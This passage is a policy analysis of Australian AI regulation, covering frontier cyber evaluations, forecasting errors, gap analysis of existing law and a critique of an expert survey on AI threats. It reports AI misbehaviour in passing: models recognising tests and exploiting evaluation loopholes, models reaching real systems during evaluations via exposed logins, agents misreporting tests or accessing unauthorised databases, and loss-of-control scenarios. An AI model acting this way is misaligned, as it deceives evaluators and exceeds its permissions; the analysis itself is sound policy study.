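In August 2025 a government could assume that a shortage of skilled attackers would limit the damage from AI. By December 2026 that assumption was much harder to defend. The attacks the NCSC described in November also weaken it, though they looked quite different from the laboratory ones. According to Martin, attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. They exploited well-known weaknesses and were noisy enough to detect easily. The agency said organisations could have prevented nearly everything it had seen by following standard security practice.

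This evidence favours an ordinary, technology-neutral duty on organisations to secure their networks. It is weaker evidence for a rule on frontier developers, because such a rule would not directly affect an attacker using an old open-weight model. The case for regulating frontier developers depends more on the range results and on the assumption that cheap models will be able to do in a year or two what only the best models can do today.

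Safeguards also matter more now that a model can carry out a whole attack, because they are a large part of what keeps the public from using the capability shown in the laboratory. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help in its tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still lets through about one request in twelve, and the company designed the tests itself. OpenAI gives only vetted users the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Thesis9. A law that relies on these safeguards needs somebody independent to test them, separately from tests of what the model can do without them. It also needs a different approach to open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

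The third change concerns how long a test stays useful. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time it was used. The institute's chief executive had expected it to last much longer, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). If parliament had written Zero Energy into a statute as the test of a dangerous model, it would have had to amend the statute almost immediately. Even a regulator that could update its own list of tests would have to work fast. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on 17 November. Anyone who wants release to depend on a government evaluation should assume that evaluators will get only days, unless the law gives them longer.

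Companies already tie test results to their own rules. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The institute said its December results supported that rating for both Astra models. A legislator could borrow this definition, which is closer to the harm than training compute, the usual legal proxy for capability. But the statute would have to define "hardened" as carefully as an analyst would.

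### Errors in both directions

A failed test is usually weaker evidence than a successful one. In April, Mythos could not complete a second range that simulated an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos later cleared all the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder. The institute noted in December that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. It called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve them.

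Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that recognises a test can look safer than it is, and a model that exploits a loophole can look more capable than it is if it passes without doing the task. Evaluators can catch some loopholes by reading records of what the model did, but it is harder to catch a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test. A government should therefore want more evidence before lifting a restriction because a model failed a test of dangerous capabilities than before imposing one because a model passed.

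The opposite error is to treat a laboratory result as if the harm had already happened. Mythos completed its simulated attacks in April, but officials still saw no matching rise in real ones in September. When the rise came, attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with cheap tools. A forecast of attacks based directly on the April result would have been wrong about the timing and probably the method.

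Tests are not always fully isolated from real systems, though. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached such systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. The tests caused these incidents, which give some evidence of how models behave when the environment is not what the testers intended.

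### How accurate forecasts have been

A law that takes two years to pass needs an assumption about AI two years from now, and recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

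| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models finish 80% of the time, by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
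| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with a solution still awaiting formal validation when Todd wrote |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters on both benchmarks and still missed by a wide margin. One reason was that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The other was that Todd misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When ability improves steadily, low scores tend to grow by multiples, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%. People who expect the later rise to be from 10% to 12% will forecast much too little progress.

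Scoring forecasts this way is somewhat biased. In October 2026, a prediction for the end of the year could already have proved too slow but not yet too fast. For instance, Todd's own forecast that frontier AI revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 looked too high but had not yet failed. Todd also chose which predictions to discuss. Still, these biases can hardly explain a score of 94% where an optimist had predicted 32%.

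Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the results and found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. The median was 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 60% on a test of simple computer use, where the result was 72.6%. The clear exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. That is only one benchmark in one year, but the institute has also repeatedly revised its own cyber forecasts upwards.

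Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. This matters for comparing regulatory options because most laws aim at effects on people, not benchmark scores. Doubling every forecast, as Todd's table might suggest, would have improved the predictions about mathematics but made the ones about jobs worse. Capability and its effects therefore need separate assumptions, each with its own evidence.

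An analyst who uses expert forecasts should probably widen the experts' ranges and then check whether the preferred option changes at either end, which is the purpose of tools such as the OECD's progress scenarios. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI's future. For one question, on how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right. Carlini saw similar overconfidence on every question.

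The cyber example gives a rough idea of how soon an assumption should expire. The August 2025 assumption lasted eight months. The April 2026 assumption stood until December, when the institute published evidence against it, but it had probably been false for almost three months by then, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. A review of cyber capability every six months would have been too slow to catch that, and Australia's bill is not due in parliament until early 2027.

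## Checking whether existing law already covers the risk

Existing law may already cover a harm that AI could cause, so evidence of a dangerous capability does not show that a country needs a new law. In a gap analysis, reviewers check whether existing law covers the harm, one use of AI at a time. Australia's Productivity Commission made gap analysis the core of its AI advice in its final report of 19 December 2025, and asked the government to finish these reviews before considering any economy-wide AI law.

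### The Productivity Commission's method

The Productivity Commission wants reviewers to first ask how people use AI, or soon will, and whether that use makes serious harm more likely than it would be without AI. Reviewers then identify who can influence the risk. Finally, they ask whether an existing rule covers the risk, or would do so if parliament extended the rule or the regulator enforced it better.

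A review of existing law can easily overlook who is able to influence the risk. Some medical software developers told Australia's regulator that hospitals should check the software's output, yet limited what hospitals could learn about its training data. If the law placed this duty only on hospitals, they would be unable to carry it out properly.

The Commission's flow chart has three stages. Reviewers first look for gaps, asking for instance whether AI makes a law harder to enforce, or whether a law written for human operators still works when software does the job. They then try to close each gap by amending or clarifying a law, using an existing institution, or improving a regulator's skills. If that fails, they consider a new law, which should be technology-neutral, do more good than harm compared with what would realistically happen without it, and add as little as possible to what major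 economies already require.

A law written specifically for AI is justified only if reviewers have found that adapting existing law would not work well enough and that technology-neutral rules are either unfeasible or too weak. The Commission accepts that some technologies meet this test. Imported cars, for example, have to satisfy Australian design rules because the government judged that neutral rules would not do enough about design defects. Supporters of rules for AI developers could use the same example, since a hospital cannot repair a defective general-purpose model, just as a driver cannot redesign a car.

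The Commission also describes four kinds of gap and how to respond to each.

| Gap | Preferred response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a harm, or makes a rare one common | A new technology-neutral rule, often added to an existing law | Sexual deepfakes |
| The law covers the harm but may not apply when AI causes it | Amend the law to make clear that it applies | The meaning of "manufacturer" in consumer law |
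| The law applies, but AI makes breaches much more likely | Stronger enforcement or higher penalties | Fraud |
| The law applies, but liability is hard to establish | Depends on the case | Nobody can show how an AI system caused an injury |

Australia dealt with deepfakes in 2024 by making it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or fake. The offence will not go out of date when the software changes, but it applies only after somebody has shared an image. Wang and colleagues suggest that this harm may also justify a technology-specific rule requiring image generators to block such pictures of real people, because anyone can make them cheaply and in bulk, and they are hard to find and remove. They concede that users can get around existing filters.

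### Why the Commission puts existing law first

The Commission argues that few of AI's risks are wholly new. Fraud, discrimination and the manipulation of public opinion all existed before AI, which mainly makes them easier or lets people commit them on a larger scale. Regulators should therefore deal with the added risk instead of treating each harm as a new problem. A law against discrimination by AI would also leave a loophole for employers who discriminate without it.

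This is a good reason to look at existing law first, but it does not show that the law will be enough. Cyberattacks are old too, but if AI ends the shortage of skilled attackers, a law that was adequate before may fail.

The Commission's other main argument is that where another law already requires the testing and record-keeping in the proposed guardrails, a second set of rules adds expense without making anyone safer. The Commission also objected that the proposal would have classed every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could have included ordinary tools such as ChatGPT.

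Businesses told the Commission that uncertainty about future rules was already discouraging investment. Some of this evidence is a better argument for deciding quickly than for deciding against an AI act. The accounting software company MYOB, for example, wanted to know whether the guardrails were still going ahead, when they might be introduced, and who in the supply chain would be legally responsible. A long series of gap analyses with no deadline would leave companies asking much the same questions.

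### The medical device review

The Commission offers a review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, as a template for other agencies. According to the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials examined the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 and the rules made under it. They considered AI in medical products, in their manufacture, and in health care where it overlapped with the TGA's work. They left out privacy, cyber security and clinical practice, which other bodies oversee. The TGA held 14 workshops with 305 participants and received 53 written responses to a public consultation.

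Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) concluded that the law was largely adequate. The Therapeutic Goods Act treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, whatever technology it uses. The TGA advised against special rules for particular types of AI, and against changing its safety requirements or risk classes for now. According to its report, *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, most respondents to the consultation agreed that the framework was flexible and largely fit for purpose. They included consumer groups and health professionals, but also companies the TGA regulates.

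The problems the review found were often about wording. The act punishes a "person" who does something prohibited, so it may be unclear who is responsible when an AI system does it. People were also unsure who counted as the "sponsor", the business legally responsible for a product in Australia, when a foreign developer offers software through an online platform. Eight of the 14 findings called for another review, including one of the TGA's own website. The Commission suggests that future gap analyses specify which AI harm each change would address and who should do any further work.

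The TGA also compared its rules with the ten proposed guardrails, which directly tests the Commission's argument about duplication. The overlap is large for risk management and testing, because manufacturers of medical devices already have to identify and reduce risks, and hold evidence that the device works, before anyone supplies it. The match is much looser for human oversight. The TGA cites general duties to manage risk and its power to attach conditions to a product's supply. It could use these to require that a person be able to intervene, but neither requires this by default. Medical devices are also among the most tightly regulated products, so the overlap is probably smaller for most other uses of AI.

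Companies can fail to comply with a law that already covers a risk. Doctors increasingly use digital scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes. Under guidance from Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), a scribe is likely to be a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments. Developers said their products only summarised, but users told the TGA that scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments the doctor had not mentioned. Such a scribe needs approval before anyone supplies it, so the failure was in enforcement rather than in the law. Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that the TGA moved to compliance action in August 2026, after 12 months of discussions with companies. The TGA had found that products gained new functions over time and that companies failed to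 monitor them. It still saw no need for new legislation.

An attempt to avoid duplicate regulation can create a gap, as happened with digital mental health tools. In 2021 the TGA excluded some of these tools from its rules because it expected another body's national standards to cover them. But according to Harradine's TGA presentation, *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (2026), those standards were voluntary and applied to services, not products. Few tools meet all the conditions for exclusion, but people in the sector still believe that every tool is excluded. The TGA called for an urgent review of the exclusion in July 2025, and a year later it was still developing options for public consultation. A reviewer who thinks another regulator covers a risk should therefore check that its rules exist, are compulsory, and apply to the same product.

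### The Gradient Institute's objection

The Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit that researches AI safety and ethics, responded to the Commission's interim report in September 2025 with *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook*. It argues that the principles in the draft recommendations would be exactly the same if "AI" were replaced with a new but well-understood technology, such as a form of transport. Gradient considers these principles reasonable for ordinary technologies and for older kinds of AI, such as credit scoring. But it argues that they are unsafe for the most advanced general-purpose models, because the principles depend on three assumptions that may be false.

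Relying on existing law assumes that AI will change gradually enough for reviewers to keep up. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) opened its public consultation in September 2024, published its findings in July 2025, and announced compliance action on AI scribes in August 2026, almost two years after the consultation began. The assumption that cyberattacks needed a human expert lasted only eight months. However, a new AI act would hardly have been faster. Slow reviews strengthen the case for giving regulators powers they can use at short notice, whether under existing law or a new act.

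Gradient also questions whether regulators can manage the risks one use at a time, because people will find new uses after the review ends. The TGA, for example, did not name health chatbots in any of its 14 findings. By July 2026, Harradine was describing rapidly growing public use of them with "no regulatory visibility or oversight", and the TGA was still working out the scope of a review. Harradine quotes a study in which language models alone identified the right condition in 95% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 35%. Newer models may do better, but a test of the model alone would have badly overstated how well it helped patients.

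The act can apply to a chatbot if its maker intends it for diagnosis, but the maker of a general-purpose model may have no such intention, even though millions of people ask the model about their symptoms. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had the same weakness.

The remaining assumption is that regulators, policymakers and courts understand the technology well enough to judge its risks. Gradient objects that even developers know little about how their models work internally. This objection seems weaker when a model has one fixed use. Regulators approve some medicines without fully understanding how they work, because trials show what happens when patients take them. But a trial tests one product for one purpose, and showing that a model summarises medical notes well reveals little about whether it gives safe advice on chest pain.

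Gradient wanted a national body to research and monitor advanced AI and advise the government, and did not ask for the guardrails. It said that broad compulsory rules were not necessarily the right step yet. Gradient does this kind of research itself, so it has some interest in the proposal, but its objection to broad compulsory rules does not depend on that interest.

### What the final report changed

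The Commission does not cite Gradient's submission in its chapter on AI, but some changes between the interim and final reports are relevant to the objection. The interim report allowed AI-specific law only where existing law could not be adapted and technology-neutral rules were "not feasible". That test was very strict, because parliament can nearly always pass a general ban on causing a harm, even if the ban achieves little. The final report also allows AI-specific law where technology-neutral rules are feasible but cannot adequately reduce the risk. This makes it considerably easier to justify a law aimed at a risk such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

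The Commission also dropped its separate recommendation to pause the guardrails, because the government had already abandoned them in its National AI Plan. It named the guardrails and the EU's AI Act as examples of law that should be a last resort. It welcomed the new AI Safety Institute, which partly meets Gradient's demand for technical capacity, provided the institute has the staff and access it needs.

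Other critics had warned that people could suffer harm while the reviews went on. The Commission replied that the reviews protect people by leading to better enforcement and amendments, and that nobody can design an AI law well without knowing where the gaps are. The Human Technology Institute, an Australian research centre, had suggested a compromise in which a quick, high-level gap analysis would guide reform of existing laws while work on the guardrails continued. The Commission objected that the guardrails, as proposed in 2024, would still have been designed without the results. That criticism of the proposal is fair, but officials could have revised the guardrails as results came in. The compromise looks better than waiting for every review to finish when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, particularly since the Commission set no deadline beyond "as soon as possible".

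The final report does not resolve Gradient's main complaint, that the Commission applies one method to all AI, from credit scoring to frontier models. The Commission supports regular reviews of existing law but does not say how often they should happen or what should trigger one. Agencies could fix this with little effort by giving each gap analysis an expiry date and listing the capabilities that would be grounds for reopening it.

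Another weakness is that the Commission assigns each review to an agency with expertise in the relevant use. That agency knows the law well but is also judging its own work, and a threat that no agency is responsible for may not be reviewed. The AI Legislation Stress Test avoided this by starting from threats.

### Following the steps that lead to harm

Wang and colleagues offer a method that can find weaknesses an ordinary gap analysis may miss. They observe that laws often work only because something else already makes the harm difficult. The obstacle may be physical, such as access to a laboratory, or it may be the cost or knowledge required. Reviewers trace the steps from an intention or a product to the harm and identify the obstacles at each one. They then work out which obstacles the existing law depends on, and whether AI could weaken them by combining several steps into one, opening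 a route that the law does not control, or making the work quicker and cheaper.

For biological weapons, much of the existing law controls dangerous materials and the laboratories that handle them. If AI only supplies knowledge, those physical obstacles probably remain, and so does much of the law's effect. A policy of keeping sensitive methods out of scientific publications would lose far more of its effect, because it depends on the knowledge being hard to find. The same AI capability can therefore defeat one safeguard and leave another largely intact, so it is not enough to ask whether biosecurity law in general covers AI.

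The method also works for less dramatic laws. The table applies it to the Therapeutic Goods Act, using the problems that the TGA identified.

| Step towards harm | What used to make it difficult | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes a tool that gives medical advice | It took money and medical expertise, so the maker usually knew it was making a medical product | A general-purpose model can give the advice without anyone having built a medical tool |
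| The tool reaches Australians | Somebody had to import it or sell it locally | People can use a model on a foreign server |
| The tool gains a new function after approval | The maker had to design and release a new version | An update or a user's instructions can add the function quickly |
| A patient follows bad advice | A clinician often stood between the tool and the patient | The patient can ask the model directly |

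The act covers software that diagnoses disease, but the table shows why this doesn't mean the risk is covered. Although the act's safety standards still make sense for AI, the TGA enforces them through an identifiable maker with a medical purpose and a sponsor it can reach. The TGA found that traditional supply controls do not work well online, and recommended reviewing the legal definition of "supply" so that it properly covers online access.

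That amendment would help with companies that do business in Australia. It would help less with a foreign developer that ignores the TGA, although app stores might agree to remove the product or at least show whether it has approval. It would do almost nothing about an open-weight model that a patient runs at home, because there may be no supplier to regulate. Regulators could then only act before the developer publishes the model, or accept the risk and warn the public. Wrong medical advice probably doesn't justify controls on publication, but regulators would face the same choice with open-weight models that could help cause much more serious harm.

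Wang and colleagues would allow technology-specific rules only if technology-neutral rules are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. This test is at least as demanding as the Commission's. But they argue that for catastrophic harms, such as an engineered pandemic, a neutral rule may be impractical because it takes effect only after the damage is done. The Commission's final wording allows the same conclusion. The two still disagree about timing, since the Commission would have the government finish its gap analyses before considering a technology-specific rule.

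## Asking experts whether current measures would hold

The AI Legislation Stress Test started from threats, whereas a gap analysis starts from uses of AI. Sadler, Grundy, Freeman and Sherburn wrote it for the Australian charity Good Ancestors, which published it on 19 August 2025. Most of its 64 experts thought current measures were inadequate against all five threats they considered. Good Ancestors used this result to argue for an act, although the experts had judged only existing measures.

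### Five threats and three questions

The threats all come from general-purpose models, and two concern AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. The table paraphrases the definitions and examples in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a cyber security submission to the government that reports the survey's results.

| Threat | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An agent pursues the user's goal incompetently, through errors or invention | An agent reports security tests that it never ran |
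| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent competently does something the user did not intend or allow | An agent doing market research breaks into a confidential database |
| Open-weight misuse | People strip the safety features from a published model and use it maliciously | Users remove the safeguards from a model that can attack computer networks |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model gives people specialist knowledge, such as how to make biological, chemical or cyber weapons | A model guides a novice through advanced hacking |
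| Loss of control | An AI system escapes human control, for instance by copying or improving itself | A self-improving system rewrites its code until nobody can understand or control it |

The threats overlap, so adding the five likelihoods together would count some cases twice. For example, a novice who builds a weapon with the help of an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards would count under both open-weight misuse and access to dangerous capabilities.

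For each threat, the experts rated how adequate current Australian Government measures were, how likely the threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be if it happened. The survey defined severity by thresholds for deaths and economic cost, and harm had to reach only one of them.

| Severity band | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
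| Limited | 1–8 | Under A$20 million |
| Moderate | 9–40 | A$20 million to A$200 million |
| Significant | 41–200 | A$200 million to A$2 billion |
| Severe | 201–1,000 | A$2 billion to A$20 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over A$20 billion |

A$20 million is a low threshold for a national risk, since one serious data breach at a large company can cost more. An expert could therefore think moderate harm is very likely without expecting any deaths.

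The likelihood bands pair a phrase with a range of percentages. "Likely or probable" starts at 55%, a "realistic probability" is 40–50%, and the band for loss of control, based on the experts' answers, is 10–20%. The phrases and ranges closely resemble the scale that British intelligence analysts use, in which 10–20% is "highly unlikely" and 25–35% is "unlikely".

### What the experts answered

| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Median likelihood of at least moderate harm | Experts who put that likelihood at 55% or more | Experts who rated severity significant or worse | Experts who rated it catastrophic |
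|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 55% or more | 71% | 48% | Not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 40–50% (implied) | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 55% or more | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 40–50% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 10–20% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

The median severity was "severe" for access to dangerous capabilities and "catastrophic" for loss of control. The experts had the least faith in current measures against loss of control, which they also considered the least likely and most damaging threat.

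Small differences in the first column mean little, since with 64 experts the gap between 78% and 86% is about five people. The gap between 78% and 93% is about ten people, which is more interesting because the same panel rated every threat.

The experts also disagreed more than the medians suggest. For loss of control, the median expert gave a chance of 10–20%, but nearly a fifth of the panel gave at least 55%. Australians for AI Safety, the campaign that issued the press release, published the full split of answers on adequacy for two threats. For open-weight misuse, 5% called current measures moderately adequate and 8% called them adequate. For unauthorised agent actions, the figures were 9% and 11%. In both cases, most of the few who disagreed with the majority called the measures adequate rather than moderately adequate. It would be useful to know which measures they had in mind, because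 they may have known of a law that the others had overlooked.

### Multiplying the bands

Multiplying likelihood by severity can't rank all the threats, because the "over A$20 billion" severity band has no upper limit. For access to dangerous capabilities, the midpoints of the likelihood and severity bands are 45% and A$11 billion, which gives A$4.95 billion. Loss of control has a midpoint likelihood of 15%, but its severity is in the "over A$20 billion" band, so there is no midpoint to multiply by.

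The experts never chose between the possible readings of the figure for loss of control. If the analyst reads it as exactly A$20 billion, the product is A$3 billion and loss of control ranks below access to dangerous capabilities. At A$33 billion, the two threats are tied at A$4.95 billion. Any higher figure puts loss of control first, and at A$100 billion it scores A$15 billion, about three times as much as access to dangerous capabilities.

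The A$11 billion figure also depends on a choice of average. It is the midpoint of the severe band, which runs from A$2 billion to A$20 billion. For a range that wide, many analysts would prefer the geometric mean (the square root of the two ends multiplied together), which is about A$6.3 billion. Using it lowers the product for dangerous capabilities to about A$2.8 billion, and loss of control then ranks first even at the bottom of its band. A minister who saw only one of these rankings would not know how easily the order could change.

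A worse problem is that neither product is an expected loss, which is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its own probability. The 45% is the chance of moderate or greater harm, so it includes events that cost A$20 million. The chance of an event costing A$11 billion can't be higher than 45% and is probably much lower.

Suppose the 45% consists of a 30% chance of losing A$100 million, a 10% chance of losing A$1 billion and a 5% chance of losing A$11 billion. These figures are invented, but they fit the ratings. The expected loss is then A$680 million (A$30 million + A$100 million + A$550 million), about a seventh of A$4.95 billion. The A$4.95 billion estimate could also be too low, since a 1% chance of a A$500 billion disaster would alone add A$5 billion to the expected loss.

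The multiplication would work if the severity rating were the average severity of everything that counted as moderate or greater harm. But the experts rated "potential severity", and that wording encourages people to picture a bad case.

The periods do not match either. The likelihood covers five years, while The Strategist and the press release describe severity as harm per year. A harm that began after one year and continued would total four times the annual figure by the end of the fifth year. Multiplying the two medians also mixes different people's answers, since the experts who thought a threat likely may not be those who thought it severe.

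### How the British original differs

The method was adapted from the UK government's national risk assessment, which avoids the main problem by estimating likelihood and impact for the same scenario. For each hazard, British officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of it, and estimate its impact and its chance of happening within five years (UK government, *Health Security Risk Assessment*, 2025). A pandemic's likelihood score is therefore the chance of the bad pandemic described, not the chance of any outbreak that kills nine people.

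This matters for the authors' most quotable comparisons, which appeared in The Strategist. They put loss of control on a par with pandemics for likelihood and consequence, and said that all five AI threats exceeded traditional security risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport. But they were comparing the chance of at least moderate harm from AI with the chance of a worst-case scenario from the British exercise. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, part of the public version of that exercise, the top likelihood band begins at 25%. Four of the five AI threats would fall in that band, probably in part because the Australian question set a lower threshold for harm.

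The Australian survey also uses severity labels differently from the British register. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the UK government rated some cyberattacks causing up to 200 deaths as "moderate". In the Australian survey, "moderate" stops at 40 deaths, and 200 would be "significant". A reader who knows the British scale will therefore think the Australian experts predicted something worse than they did.

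None of this shows that the AI threats are small. Loss of control could well be as dangerous as a pandemic. To find out whether experts think so, somebody would have to ask them about the likelihood and impact of a specific loss-of-control scenario.

### From "inadequate" to "pass an AI act"

The experts rated "measures", which include funding, guidance and staff as well as law. But according to the press release, they had found current *laws* inadequate, and InnovationAus repeated this change in its headline, *Gap analysis shows existing laws ‘inadequate’ for AI age*. The difference matters because the weakness may be in enforcement, as it was with the AI scribes, rather than in the law.

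The press release also says that 42% of the experts expected catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities "unless Government puts effective regulation in place". The severity question, as Good Ancestors describes it, did not include that condition. It asked how bad the harm could be if it happened, so the 42% applies only on the assumption that it does.

None of the three questions asked the experts to rate an AI act or compare it with another option. The act is the authors' own recommendation. The press release is fairly careful in one place, where it says that the *report* found an act best placed to make developers assess their models' risks. It is less careful when it quotes Luke Freeman, one of the authors, saying that the report gives "concrete evidence about which approach would actually work", because the survey tested only the current approach.

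People can agree that existing measures fall short and still disagree about the remedy. In its response to the Productivity Commission's interim report, the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, wanted work on mandatory guardrails to continue as a priority but opposed a comprehensive AI act. It preferred to expand current laws and add targeted ones where necessary. The Gradient Institute had similar worries about advanced AI and asked for a national monitoring body.

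Good Ancestors itself has used the same ratings to support several remedies. Its August 2025 submission made ten recommendations, with a safety institute first and an AI act second. In September it also suggested diplomacy to slow the race between the United States and China, and extending the law on critical infrastructure. By April 2026, Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) was citing the 78–93% range to support transparency duties and an incident reporting scheme. All of these may be good ideas, but if the ratings are compatible with all of them, a government can't use the ratings to choose among them.

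Whether an act would help depends heavily on the threat. The act Good Ancestors proposed would make leading developers publish safety frameworks and the results of tests on each model. It would also require tougher safeguards for open-weight models and let a regulator or minister mandate compliance with international standards. Rules like these could plausibly improve the agents that Australian businesses buy, but they would do much less about a laboratory in California that loses control of a model it has never sold in Australia. Some of the 93% of experts who rated measures against loss of control as inadequate may have thought no Australian law could be adequate.

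To argue for regulating developers, Sadler compares leaving AI safety to Australian businesses with telling people to install their own airbags, which recalls the Productivity Commission's example of imported cars. This is a good reason to want some rule for developers, but it does not depend on the survey.

### Who the 64 experts were

The press release says the experts came from "top universities, law firms and AI labs". It names a few, including Justin Olive of Arcadia Impact, Jamie Freestone of the Australian National University and Alexander Saeri of MIT FutureTech. Neither the press release nor the submission says how the organisers found the 64 experts, how many people they invited, or how many declined. Nor do they break down the ratings by field, which matters because a lawyer may know what Australian law requires but little about what a model can contribute to a biological weapon,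 and the reverse may be true of a model evaluator.

The missing response rate is a weakness because people who already worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey from a charity focused on its risks. Suppose the organisers had invited 200 experts, half of whom thought current measures inadequate. If 50 of that half had replied and only 10 of the others, 83% of respondents would have rated the measures inadequate.

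That example assumes worried experts are five times as likely to reply as others. For an evenly divided profession to yield 93%, they would have to be about 13 times as likely. Selection may well have inflated the figures, but only extreme selection could account for all of them. It also doesn't easily explain why the same people judged some threats more harshly than others.

Good Ancestors had called for an AI act well before the results appeared. Its *Australian AI Policy White Paper* recommended one in 2025, and its *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia’s AI Safety Deficit* repeated the call when OpenAI released the model that August. Australians for AI Safety's scorecard for that year's election also recommended an act and rated parties on whether they supported one. Sadler, the stress test's lead author, was that group's spokesperson, according to its *Study reveals record-low public trust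 in Artificial Intelligence as new scorecard*.

The sponsor chose the threats, wrote the definitions and assembled the panel. Advocates can run honest surveys, and few others would have run this one, but a sceptic would want to see how the sponsor made those choices. All five threats were ones the authors thought regulators were missing. If the survey had also included AI in medical devices, which the authors consider well regulated, readers could have checked whether the panel would rate any current measures as adequate.

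### The missing question about cost

The three questions don't mention the downsides of stronger measures, which makes "inadequate" an easy answer. Experts might still want to reduce the risk from open-weight models if that left Australian researchers and security companies with fewer models to use, but the survey can't show whether they would. Good Ancestors accepts that open-weight models help defenders as well as attackers.

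Experts also need a shared standard for "adequate". Two experts may agree that a measure leaves a 5% chance of disaster, but one may rate it inadequate for that reason while the other rates it adequate because removing the remaining risk would be too expensive.

The published ratings are consistent with an expected loss of either A$4.95 billion or, as in the invented breakdown, A$680 million. Whether a government should adopt a rule can depend on which figure is right. A rule that cost A$1 billion over five years and halved the harm from dangerous capabilities would save about A$2.5 billion at the higher figure, which makes it clearly worthwhile, but only A$340 million at the lower one, about a third of its cost.

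### The case for the design

The best defence of the stress test is that it was meant only to find out whether current measures might fail, which should happen before anyone chooses a law. Banking regulators similarly test whether banks would survive a recession, and nobody criticises those tests for not identifying the best banking law.

The study was also needed because there are no useful statistics on AI systems escaping human control. It rated likelihood, severity and the adequacy of current measures separately, so readers can see that loss of control was judged a less likely but much worse danger. It also offers its method, definitions and scenarios for regulators and security agencies to reuse.

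The broad finding is also fairly robust. About 50 of the 64 experts rated measures against unreliable agents as inadequate, the lowest share for any threat. Excluding 16 of those 50 as committed campaigners would still leave 34 of 48 experts (71%) who rated the measures inadequate.

Later events suggest that the survey covered the right things. In November 2026, iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that the government had proposed a regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. That sounds like an unauthorised agent action, though it would count towards the survey's likelihood question only if it did at least moderate harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reported the same month that frontier companies would face enforceable duties under new legislation. The government's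 change of mind is some political vindication for the survey, but not evidence that the duties will work better than the alternatives.

The ratings therefore gave the government good reason in 2025 to investigate these threats urgently and make somebody responsible for them, but very little reason to prefer an AI act to, say, a safety institute plus stronger powers for existing regulators.

### How to repeat the test

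A government agency could run a better version without much more work. Most of the changes concern what the experts see before they answer.

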